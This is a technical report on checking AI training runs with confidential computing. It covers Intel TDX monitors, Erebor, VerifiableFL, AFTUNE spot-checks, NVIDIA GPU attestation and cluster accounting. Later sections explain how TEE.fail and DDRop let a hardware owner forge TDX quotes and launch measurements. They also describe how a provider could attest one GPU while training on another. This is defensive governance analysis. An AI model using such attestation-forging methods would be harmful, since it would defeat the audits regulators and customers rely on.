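Erebor, which runs on TDX, removes the need to trust the kernel. Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, divide the processor's kernel mode into two parts. A small monitor keeps full privileges, and the kernel gives up the instructions that could be used against the monitor. The guest starts roughly like this:

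1. The guest loads only the firmware and the monitor at first, and TDX measures both.
2. The monitor scans the kernel for restricted instructions and refuses to start it if it finds any.
3. The monitor starts the kernel with reduced privileges. It makes the kernel's code read-only and keeps its own memory out of the kernel's reach.
4. When the kernel needs a restricted operation, such as changing which memory a program can use, it calls the monitor. The monitor checks the request before carrying it out.

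TDCALL is one of the restricted instructions, so only the monitor can request a quote. A verifier who sees the monitor's measurement therefore knows which program made the request, even though the quote has no field for this. The verifier also doesn't need a reference value for the kernel, because the monitor checks the kernel's code directly.

Unlike partitioning, Erebor needs no changes to the hypervisor, which is an advantage for a provider that rents its servers. Each call to the monitor takes 1,224 CPU cycles, compared with 684 for an ordinary system call and 5,276 for a call from the guest to the host. Zhang and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.5 to 13.2 percent on five real programs. The largest was for llama.cpp running a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the CPU.

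Zhang and colleagues built Erebor to stop a service from leaking its clients' data. They assume that the provider wants to see the data but returns correct results, whereas the verifier of a training run suspects that the results are wrong. Erebor's method of protecting the monitor applies to both problems, but someone would still have to write the code that checks the training.

The prototype would also need considerable work to run a modern training job. It doesn't support GPUs, and it disables loadable kernel modules, which Linux normally uses to load NVIDIA's driver. Once a client's data arrives, the sandbox stops any program that makes an ordinary system call, so the program must load its files beforehand. That would be difficult with a dataset too large for memory.

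Zhang and colleagues compare Erebor with Veil and NestedSGX, two AMD systems that protect a program from the guest's kernel, and criticise both because the protected program can still send data out. This matters less for a monitor, because the verifier has reviewed the monitor and mainly needs to protect it from everything else. But like partitioning, these systems need changes to the hypervisor.

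### Running the monitor in a separate trust domain

The monitor could instead run in its own trust domain, separate from the training job's. The two would not share a kernel, and the TDX module would isolate them as it isolates two customers' virtual machines. Each would have its own quote, so the verifier could reliably identify the monitor as the program that requested its quote.

However, a monitor outside the training job's virtual machine couldn't see into the job. Uesugi and Kourai (2026), in *Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF*, explain that memory encryption prevents security software from inspecting a confidential virtual machine from outside. Earlier systems therefore placed helper programs inside the machine, which brings back the problem of a shared guest.

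A separate monitor would be most useful between the training job and its data. It could hold the agreed dataset and send it to the job's trust domain one batch at a time, counting the batches. The customer would then know how many times the job had received the dataset, but not whether it had used every batch for training. The monitor could also receive and hash each checkpoint.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the overhead of splitting a job this way. It was designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains on its own data and sends an updated model to a central party, which combines the updates. Any participant might skip a step or use the wrong data.

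VerifiableFL runs each task in a separate protected environment, which produces a signed record with hashes of the task's inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links the records by matching each output to the next task's input. If an organisation agreed to add privacy-protecting noise to its updates but sent them without it, the auditor would see from the records that the updates went straight from training to the central party, without the noise-adding task.

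Guo and colleagues call these environments exclaves. An exclave protects the integrity of its code and data but not their secrecy. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor, so an attacker who read all of the exclave's memory still couldn't forge a record. TDX currently keeps its attestation key in the quoting enclave's protected memory, which Guo and colleagues criticise because side-channel attacks on SGX might expose the key.

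Real exclaves would need changes to AMD's firmware, so the prototype imitates them. A virtual TPM signs the records at the highest privilege level in the guest, and the task runs at a lower one. The task's code can't reach the signing key, but the program that hashes the inputs and outputs runs at the same level as the task. The auditor therefore has to approve the task's code. If an approved task contains a flaw that lets an attacker control the hashing program, the attacker could still get a false record signed without reaching the key.

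Training GPT-2 with VerifiableFL was just under 10 percent slower than training it without protection. Running the same job in ordinary confidential virtual machines, without the separate tasks, was 4 percent slower than unprotected training. The federated learning framework, which includes moving the model between machines, accounted for 17 percent of VerifiableFL's running time. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of input took 687 milliseconds.

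With 100 organisations and 1,000 rounds of training, the auditor needed 19 seconds to check the signatures and link the records. The integrity checks cut the disk's reading speed by 62 percent, but the overall slowdown was much smaller, partly because training doesn't usually read at full disk speed.

### Rechecking part of the training afterwards

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, doesn't need a trustworthy monitor during training. The provider trains on its normal GPUs and saves evidence during the run. Later, the client picks parts of the run, and a TEE recomputes them. The TEE runs the checking program and none of the provider's training code, so the provider's kernel and training script have no direct way to interfere.

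A neural network processes data through a series of layers, and training repeats this for many steps. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. It works as follows:

1. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block, along with the weights at the start and end. It sends hashes of them to the client.
2. When training ends, the client chooses some blocks at random.
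3. A TEE loads the saved values for each chosen block and checks them against the hashes.
4. The TEE repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with the saved ones.

The provider has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will choose. If it skipped part of the work or used different data, the affected blocks shouldn't match. Neighbouring blocks share the values at their boundary, so the provider can't give them different values there.

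The chance of finding a problem depends on how many blocks it affects. If N is the total number of blocks, k is the number of bad ones, and the client checks n, the probability of missing them all is:

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n blocks from N. For a run with 1,000 blocks, the probability of finding at least one bad block is:

| Bad blocks | Client checks 10 | Client checks 100 |
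|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are much better at finding widespread shortcuts, such as a missing pass over the data, than at finding a small change to a few steps. A client worried about poisoned data can choose blocks less evenly and check the input block at every step. This confirms which data entered the model, with a fraction of the computation needed to repeat the whole run.

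The AFTUNE paper also claims that the existence of the hashes proves that training took place. This claim is too strong, because a provider can hash any numbers it likes. The hashes become evidence only when someone checks the calculations behind them.

The comparison in step 4 has to allow for small differences, because different processors round numbers differently. In the training tests, these differences were small enough for a useful check. When the system checked a finished model's answers in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, the differences were large enough for a dishonest provider to hide changes among them. Using a more precise format reduced the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

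Saving the evidence increased training time by 11 to 28 percent for Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller increases for larger blocks. Training ViT-Large, a much smaller image model, entirely inside a TEE took about 31 times as long as normal. Checking one of Llama's largest blocks took 76 seconds in the TEE, and several TEEs can check different blocks in parallel.

Storage is a bigger practical problem. With the largest blocks, Llama needed 131 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, three passes over a dataset of 10,000 examples would produce about 1.9 terabytes. The provider has to keep all of it until the client finishes checking, and the client should treat missing data as a failed check.

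### Choosing a remedy for the fine-tuning job

For an ordinary fine-tuning contract, a locked guest with an approved script is probably the best place to start. It adds little processing time, and the monitor can see everything it needs. AFTUNE's checks don't depend on what happened inside the guest, so they would be a useful addition if the customer worries about flaws in it.

A provider that wants to keep its training script private needs a different arrangement. Partitioning seems the most promising on TDX, because the monitor can be small and fixed while the provider's software changes. But the evidence for it is still limited, because none of the works discussed here tests a monitor on TDX against hostile training code that uses a GPU. Intel's specification describes the mechanism without testing it on a training job, and Erebor's tests ran without GPUs. VerifiableFL trained on GPUs,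 but on AMD machines and with code that the auditor had approved.

How much protection the verifier needs also depends on what the provider controls. The table below assumes that the verifier has checked the monitor's reference value and key, and that the processor's keys are still secret. The assumption that the processor's keys are secret is hardest to justify when the provider owns the machine.

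| | Provider controls only the host | Provider controls only the guest's code | Provider controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The quote identifies the software that started** | Yes | Yes, but this helps only if the verifier has reviewed the software | Yes, with the same condition |
| **TDX keeps the provider out of the monitor's memory** | Yes | No, if they share a guest | No, if they share a guest |
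| **An ordinary monitor's record is reliable** | Yes, if the guest withstands hostile input from the host | Only if the provider's code can't gain kernel privileges or feed the monitor false information | Only under the same conditions, and the host can cooperate with code in the guest |
| **Isolating the monitor helps** | A little, if an attacker exploits the training software | A lot, but the monitor must also observe the training directly | A lot against software attacks, but not against physical ones |
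| **Rechecking sampled blocks helps** | A little, mainly by catching errors | Yes, with a probability that depends on the number of bad blocks | Yes, if the provider can't break into the TEE that does the checking |
| **The provider can stop the job or withhold evidence** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

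## Whether the evidence reaches the GPUs and a cluster of machines

In the fine-tuning job, the processor reads the dataset and runs the training script, but a GPU does nearly all the arithmetic. For most of the run, the weights are in the GPU's memory, which TDX neither encrypts nor measures. The quote could look the same whether the guest used an NVIDIA H100 in its protected mode or an ordinary GPU whose memory the host could read and change. The verifier therefore needs a second report from the GPU.

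NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the Blackwell generation. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as a TDX guest. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100. Their test machine had AMD processors, but NVIDIA's part should work much the same way under TDX.

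### How a GPU reports its firmware

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It then mixes the secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, and a chain of certificates links this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Attestation goes roughly like this:

1. A program in the guest fetches the GPU's certificates. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
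2. The program sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report with that number, 64 measurement records covering its firmware and configuration, and the version numbers of its firmware and driver.
3. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.
4. If everything matches, the guest can mark the GPU as ready for work.

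The guest can also send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed token.

The report doesn't cover the training data or the programs that the guest sends to the GPU. It includes a driver version number but doesn't show that the driver is trustworthy. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by the security company CENSUS, warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted session between the guest and the GPU. The verifier has to check the driver through the guest's own measurements, for example with a read-only disk image or IMA.

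### The encrypted session between the guest and the GPU

The driver and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. They derive 44 keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so the driver encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory shared with the host. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

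A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of that memory and hides most of the control registers. When Gu and colleagues read every position in the H100's 16-megabyte register space, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most registers do.

Gu and colleagues also found that the host can see and change some of the bookkeeping data around encrypted commands. The host can't alter a command, but it might be able to drop, repeat or reorder some of them. They say this could partly undermine the integrity of execution, and they reported it to NVIDIA. They couldn't establish how well NVIDIA protects the path that carries training data and GPU programs, because the software that handles it is closed-source. This leaves a gap for a verifier, because that path carries most of what matters in a training run.

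### What ties the two reports together

The verifier now has a quote backed by Intel's certificates and a GPU report backed by NVIDIA's. A genuine report from a GPU in another server would also pass NVIDIA's checks, so the verifier still needs evidence that the GPU in the report is attached to this guest.

The usual method is to put a hash of the GPU report in REPORTDATA. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes a working system from Manifold Labs and Intel that rents out GPU servers belonging to anonymous owners. About every 72 minutes, a validator on the network sends each guest a new random number. The guest collects reports from all its GPUs and binds them, with the random number, into a TDX quote. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote, and a separate service compares the measurements with reference values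 and checks the GPU evidence. A server that fails any check gets no more work.

This binding shows that software in the guest had those GPU reports when it requested the quote, but it doesn't directly show that the guest trains on those GPUs. To conclude that, the verifier has to trust that the driver and the attestation program fetched the reports from the same GPUs they share session keys with. If the provider could replace either program after boot, it could attest one GPU and train on another.

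The host also assigns GPUs to guests, and it might change the assignments later. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this out of PAL\*M's formal model. They assume that the GPU and the guest agree on their keys before the trust domain launches. This doesn't fit Gu and colleagues' account, in which the driver inside the guest negotiates the keys, so the guest must already be running.

The omission is probably less serious than it sounds. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can reset itself, deleting its session keys and wiping its protected memory before the rest of the machine can see that memory. A replacement GPU wouldn't have the old keys either, so the next encrypted transfer should fail. The risk is that the guest's software then quietly sets up a session with the new GPU and carries on, leaving the verifier with a report for a GPU that did only part of the work. Approved software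 should stop, or request a new report and record the change.

### The CENSUS evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested the whole arrangement in early 2025 on Google Cloud machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and H100s, which Google was then offering as a private preview. Intel Trust Authority can check a trust domain and its GPUs together, but this combined check didn't work on Google Cloud at the time. CENSUS therefore linked the two reports by hand:

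1. The client sends a random number to a server program in the guest. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and returns the certificate with a TDX quote. REPORTDATA covers the random number and the certificate's hash.
2. The client checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection, making sure that the other end uses the same certificate.
3. The server program generates a second random number, has the GPU attested, and returns NVIDIA's token over that connection.
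4. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's service and uploads its work through the same server program.

The basic attestation steps worked as expected, but the link between the reports is weaker than in Patidar and colleagues' system. The client chooses the random number for the quote, while the server program chooses the one for the GPU. The client must therefore trust the server program to ensure that the GPU report is recent. A provider that could alter that program might return an old token, or one from a different machine. Letting the client choose both numbers would fix the first problem.

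The quote also contains nothing about the GPU. Only a live connection links the CPU and GPU reports, which is enough for a client about to upload its data. An auditor who receives the saved quote and token a year later could not tell whether they came from the same machine.

Some of the other findings affect anyone who checks these reports. CENSUS could reproduce Google's firmware measurement with a Google tool, but Google didn't supply the firmware's source code. Intel had no official method for rebuilding the TDX module to check its measurement. CENSUS also concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key, so Intel could in principle sign an altered quote. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but a government checking a foreign developer might take the risk more seriously.

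CENSUS also found a bug in Intel Trust Authority, and advises clients to compare each token from the service with the original quote. A combined service saves the verifier from writing a lot of code, but a verifier that reads only the final verdict trusts the service instead of the hardware.

### What TDX Connect changes

TDX Connect is Intel's method for admitting a device into a trust domain so that the device can directly read and write the guest's private memory. The processor and the device authenticate each other and encrypt the link between them, which runs over PCIe, the standard connection for GPUs and network cards. Trusted software on the host platform checks the device's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the guest, which accepts or rejects the device. The TDX module then manages the device's access to private memory, and the hardware blocks devices that the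 guest hasn't accepted.

Data would no longer need to go through bounce buffers, so transfers would be faster and a driver would have fewer chances to send something unprotected. The binding would also be stronger, because the TDX module would help control which device the guest is using. The guest's software would still make the final decision to accept the device.

The processor and the GPU both have to support this. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), any PCIe switch between them also has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Intel said in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned to support the matching feature on Blackwell.

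The software has taken longer. Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both still used bounce buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases for the Linux work: encrypting the link, letting the guest lock and accept a device, allowing direct memory access, and attesting the device. The first two phases alone wouldn't give a verifier much evidence. Intel's own link-encryption patches, *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, were still under review in March.

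Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran their benchmarks on a server with Xeon 6 processors and eight B200s, which is about the best case for TDX Connect. In June they wrote that the hardware and driver support TDX Connect needs was not yet shipping for that system. For now, a verifier should assume that a confidential GPU uses bounce buffers unless the provider can show otherwise.

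### Training on eight GPUs in one server

Models too large for one GPU need several, which exchange data constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single guest. The switches are attested along with the GPUs, but NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. Blackwell servers can encrypt NVLink traffic across up to eight GPUs.

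Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured how much this protection slows training. They ran each job twice on the same machine, once in a TDX guest with the GPUs in confidential mode and once with both protections off.

| Training job on eight B200s | Unprotected step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, bfloat16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
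| Same model, FP8 (8-bit numbers) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The GPUs' arithmetic was no slower. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and they recommend bfloat16 for confidential training because FP8 lost more performance.

These results are better than earlier ones. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long as normal on average, and 41.64 times as long in the worst case. The GPUs combined their results in many small exchanges, each of which incurred the overhead of protection. Grouping the exchanges into larger batches reduced the average to 3.03 times. The two studies used different models and numbers of GPUs, so comparing them shows only roughly how much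 performance has improved.

Confidential mode also disables the tools that trace individual GPU operations, because they could leak protected data. A monitor in the guest can observe what the driver and PyTorch send to the GPU, but it can't use NVIDIA's profiler to confirm what ran.

A monitor can still copy the weights off the GPUs and hash them. The encrypted link carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A 41-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 takes up 82 gigabytes, or about 10 on each of eight GPUs, so copying from all eight at once would take roughly a second. Hashing the weights would take about two and a half minutes at the speed PAL\*M achieved with Llama, though the monitor could hash several parts in parallel.

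### Counting the reports from 1,000 servers

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and runs one guest on each server. Each round of attestation produces 1,000 TDX quotes and 8,000 GPU reports. Hopper servers would add 4,000 switch reports. If attestation repeats every 72 minutes, as in Patidar and colleagues' system, the run needs 600 rounds, or 600,000 quotes and 4.8 million GPU reports.

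Software can easily check that many signatures. It can also catch a GPU that appears under two servers in the same round, because each GPU has its own identity certificate. The harder problem is that 1,000 valid quotes can't rule out an additional server, since they show only that at least 1,000 approved guests exist.

The approved software could deal with part of this by keeping a closed membership list:

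1. Each guest generates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its first quote.
2. A coordinator checks the quotes and makes a list of the 1,000 public keys and the GPUs behind them.
3. Each guest accepts training traffic only from the keys on the list.
4. Each guest includes the list's hash in all its later quotes.

If the provider gave the verifier a list that left out one server, the list's hash wouldn't match the one in the quotes. If the provider left the server off the real list, the other guests would refuse its traffic. Some servers in a cluster this size will fail during a month of training, so the software also needs to record each replacement and issue a new list.

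A closed list shows which machines took part through the approved software, but it gives no information about the provider's other machines. Further training on those machines would change the hash of the weights, but using them beforehand to generate some of the training data would be harder to detect.

A rough calculation can catch large omissions. In Asad and Grunseid's bfloat16 test, each GPU performed about 550 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, close to the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. If the model's size and the amount of training data imply three times as many operations, other machines must have done some of the training. One extra server would add only 0.1 percent, too little for such an estimate to detect.

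To find undeclared machines, the verifier needs evidence from outside the cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible mechanisms. Cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring could be used today. However, billing records don't cover machines a developer owns, and the verifier can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone.

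### Traffic between servers

In the most common form of distributed training, each server works on a different share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The servers then average these changes, called gradients, and apply the same update. A server that sends false gradients can therefore affect every copy of the model. A proof about one server's inputs and outputs is incomplete unless it also covers what that server received from all the others.

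Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could attest its own share of the dataset, and that the verifier could multiply the multiset hashes to get the hash of the whole dataset. In the earlier example with a prime of 101, one server might read the records with hashes of 5 and 7, and another the record with a hash of 11. Their results, 35 and 11, multiply to 385, which again leaves a remainder of 82. The combined hash accounts for the data but not for the gradients. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave corrupted servers to future work, and Atlas also leaves distributed training for later.

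Attested connections would close much of this gap. The host controls the network, so the guests have to encrypt and authenticate their own traffic. If each guest also checks the other's quote before connecting, that check confirms that the gradients it receives came from approved software. *C8s* (2026) describes a similar design for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It supports TDX, combines the processor and GPU evidence for each server into one report, and links the servers through attested connections. The design is for confidential computing in general, so a training system would still need to add the closed list and the records of the run.

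Speed may be a bigger obstacle. Large clusters normally let network cards read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from one GPU to its host processor, across the network to another host processor, and then to the second GPU, passing through bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows a job.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate. If many servers trained copies of the 41-billion-parameter model together, each GPU would send about 20 gigabytes of gradients per step and receive the same amount, using a standard averaging method. At 10 gigabytes per second, this would take about 2 seconds if the link could handle both directions at full speed, or 4 if it couldn't. The confidential step on one server took 15.8 seconds, so the network could add 13 to 25 percent unless the exchange overlapped with the arithmetic.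 Encrypting the network traffic could add more. TDX Connect would remove most of this delay if both the GPUs and the network cards supported it.

### How much the processor's evidence matters for frontier training

One can reasonably doubt the value of TDX for the largest training runs. The GPUs do the work that makes a model dangerous or valuable, and a quote identifies only the software on the processor beside them. Some of the newest systems don't use Intel processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack with Vera Rubin NVL72, whose processors are NVIDIA's own, so there would be no TDX quote to check. On this view, a regulator would do better to get its evidence from the accelerators, for example from a counter in each chip that records the number of operations performed.

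The main reply is that the guest controls what the GPUs train. It selects the dataset, loads the programs onto the GPU and starts each operation, and the GPU's report covers none of this. An operation counter could show that a chip had done a great deal of arithmetic, but not whether it used the agreed dataset. Intel processors also remain common in these machines. For example, they are the host processors in NVIDIA's DGX B300 and DGX Rubin NVL8 systems.

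The counters aren't available yet either. Ansari classes them as needing research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, then another 4 years for them to become widespread enough.

The better choice depends on what the verifier wants to know. To check which data and code produced a particular model, it needs the processor's evidence, from TDX or an equivalent, as well as the GPU reports. To check that a developer hasn't exceeded a limit on total computation, it mainly needs to account for every chip, and TDX helps little with that.

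## Whether the evidence holds when the provider owns the hardware

A verifier can rely on a quote only if the processor's keys stay secret and the TDX module stores the measurements correctly. Interfering with either is hard for a provider that rents servers, because another company guards the building, but a provider that owns its servers can remove one from the rack, open it and work on it for weeks.

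Many who doubt TDX for this reason want hardware to play a larger part in governing AI. Petrie and Aarne value records backed by TEEs because developers could adopt them quickly, but consider them "probably not secure against sophisticated actors if they have unrestricted physical access". O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that chip designers have mostly tried to protect a chip's users from outsiders, but when a regulator relies on the chip to check its user, the user may be the attacker. They want research on tamper-proofing before anyone relies on a TEE whose owner has unsupervised access to it.

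How much protection a verifier needs depends on how far the provider would go. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from earlier work, to which the table adds examples:

| Setting | What the attacker will do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery | A provider tempted to skip one of three passes over the data |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends a lot but still wants to avoid discovery | A large developer hiding a training run from a regulator |
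| Openly adversarial | Spends heavily and doesn't mind discovery | A government that has decided to break a treaty |

Estimates of when TEEs will be ready differ, partly because they measure different things. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), companies could comply with a rule requiring TEE evidence for inference within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to four years for TEEs on AI chips, but notes that new chips may be necessary because it is unclear how well current ones resist an attacker. Ansari thinks TDX is more relevant to governance than SGX because it can isolate a whole training machine, but still says TEE attestation on AI accelerators needs research and development. Honest companies could probably comply with a rule requiring TEE evidence years before the hardware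 could prevent cheating.

### What TEE.fail and DDRop broke

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out physical attacks on server memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it bought second-hand. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment.

TEE.fail is one of several recent attacks that use an interposer, a circuit board placed between a processor and its memory. The table compares it with the older Battering RAM, which The Hacker News described in 2025, and the newer DDRop. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and only the DDR5 servers run TDX in these tests.

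| | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDRop (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| **Access** | Physical access to the memory | Physical access and control of the host's operating system | One brief visit and control of the host's software |
| **Platforms** | SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
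| **Guarantee lost** | Integrity of protected memory | Secrecy of keys, including the key that certifies TDX quotes | Integrity of protected memory and, on TDX, of the launch measurement |

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from a machine that was fully up to date according to Intel's data. This key is normally used to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. With a copy of it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any TDX measurements they liked, on any computer, without a TEE. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the research applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6.

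Researchers who forged TDX quotes also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer, while their own workload ran without protection. Putting a hash of the GPU report in REPORTDATA can't prevent this, because someone who can forge the quote can put any hash in it.

Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves wouldn't be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took an application's private key directly from an SGX enclave, without using the certification key, and extracted signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. In the fine-tuning job, the monitor's signing key could be targeted in the same way. Anyone who had it could sign false training records, and every quote would still be genuine.

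In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) falsified a guest's launch measurement without a stolen key. They launched a guest running software of their choice and made the TDX module report the measurement of a different, trusted guest. The quoting enclave would then sign the false measurement as usual. This worked even under TDX's stronger memory-integrity mode. Under the default mode, they could also read another guest's memory and switch that guest into debug mode without the change appearing in its attestation.

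The forged launch measurement is the most damaging of these results for a verifier of training. Trust in the RTMRs depends on the MRTD, so a provider that can forge the MRTD can start its own firmware and have it record the approved digests. All six of the verifier's checks would then pass on a genuine, fully patched Intel processor.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from it. The $159 cost excludes assembly and the months of research behind the design. But De Meulemeester and colleagues have released their designs, so the next attacker can skip most of that research.

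### How far one stolen key reaches

Intel's certificate for a provisioning certification key identifies a processor at a certain patch level, not a guest, customer or training job, so a thief can use the key to sign quotes for any of them. A provider could take the key from one old server, run every job on unprotected machines, and answer each customer's fresh challenge with a forged quote.

A stolen key can also cast doubt on past runs. If the provider extracts a key in 2028, it could forge a quote for a run that supposedly took place in 2026. A verifier can guard against this by recording each quote in an append-only log when it arrives, but quotes that only the provider stored would not be protected.

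A stolen key does limited damage. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that each quote comes with a platform identifier unique to the processor. If a provider used one stolen key to sign quotes for 1,000 servers, the quotes would all have the same identifier, and a verifier who compared them would notice. The provider would need 1,000 keys to imitate the whole cluster.

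The provider may not need to imitate the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. One server with a forged quote could join the approved membership list and connect the declared run to undeclared machines.

When machines share a secret, stealing it from one of them does much more damage. The Secret blockchain network, which uses SGX to keep contracts private, gives every validator the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single node, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A training system should instead give each guest its own signing key.

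### Intel's reply

Intel says TDX was never meant to stop these attacks. *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2025) repeats a limit that Intel had published in 2021. When an attacker has physical access, Intel's server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against changes or the replay of old data. Intel therefore doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

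Intel published that document on 27 October 2025 and said the next day that TEE.fail didn't change its position. The document also covers a potential attack, reported by Fortanix, that would need an interposer able to replay old data. Intel had therefore ruled out protection against attacks broadly like DDRop almost a year before DDRop appeared. AMD takes the same view of physical attacks in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

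This answer is fairly reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, who mainly wants protection from other tenants, hackers and remote administrators. None of them can install an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Some risk remains because, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, an attacker could reach a guarded machine through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or governments that compel access.

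A TDX quote gives little assurance to someone auditing the cloud's owner. Intel advises anyone relying on a quote to understand how the platform behind it is physically protected. Here the company under audit employs the guards and technicians, and it may be the attacker. Intel has in effect said that TDX doesn't protect the auditor from that company.

TDX evidence still has some value when the provider owns the hardware. Without it, one engineer could falsify a training record by editing a text file. To falsify TDX evidence, the provider has to modify servers and keep the staff involved quiet, and an employee or an inspector might expose the scheme. That may be enough to deter a minimally adversarial provider, for whom the risk of exposure is now a much bigger obstacle than the price of the equipment. It would be much less likely to deter a covert attacker with a large budget, and it would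 not deter an attacker who acts openly.

### Networks that accept machines from strangers

Some networks let anyone add a server, anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. The GPU rental system from Manifold Labs and Intel, where server owners are anonymous, works this way, as do several blockchain projects. The owners have physical access to their machines and may also have a financial reason to attack them.

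Chuang and colleagues tested BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem that handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep its operators honest. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. Frequent attestation challenges wouldn't help, because an operator with a stolen key can answer each one correctly.

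An AI developer under audit has the same physical access to its hardware as these anonymous owners, but the regulator knows who the developer is. The regulator can visit its buildings, question its staff and fine it, whereas an anonymous owner caught cheating might lose only a deposit and return under another name. But a frontier developer could gain much more from cheating successfully and can afford better engineers.

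After TEE.fail, several of these networks began checking where machines are located or accepting only processors on an approved list. The change is sensible, but it means strangers can no longer join just by passing attestation.

### Tying a quote to a known data centre

A quote doesn't show where the machine is. A "proof of cloud" adds evidence that the machine belongs to a known data centre company. Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, explains that a TEE is trustworthy only if no malicious party can reach the hardware, so the user has to trust the hosting company and needs to know which company it is.

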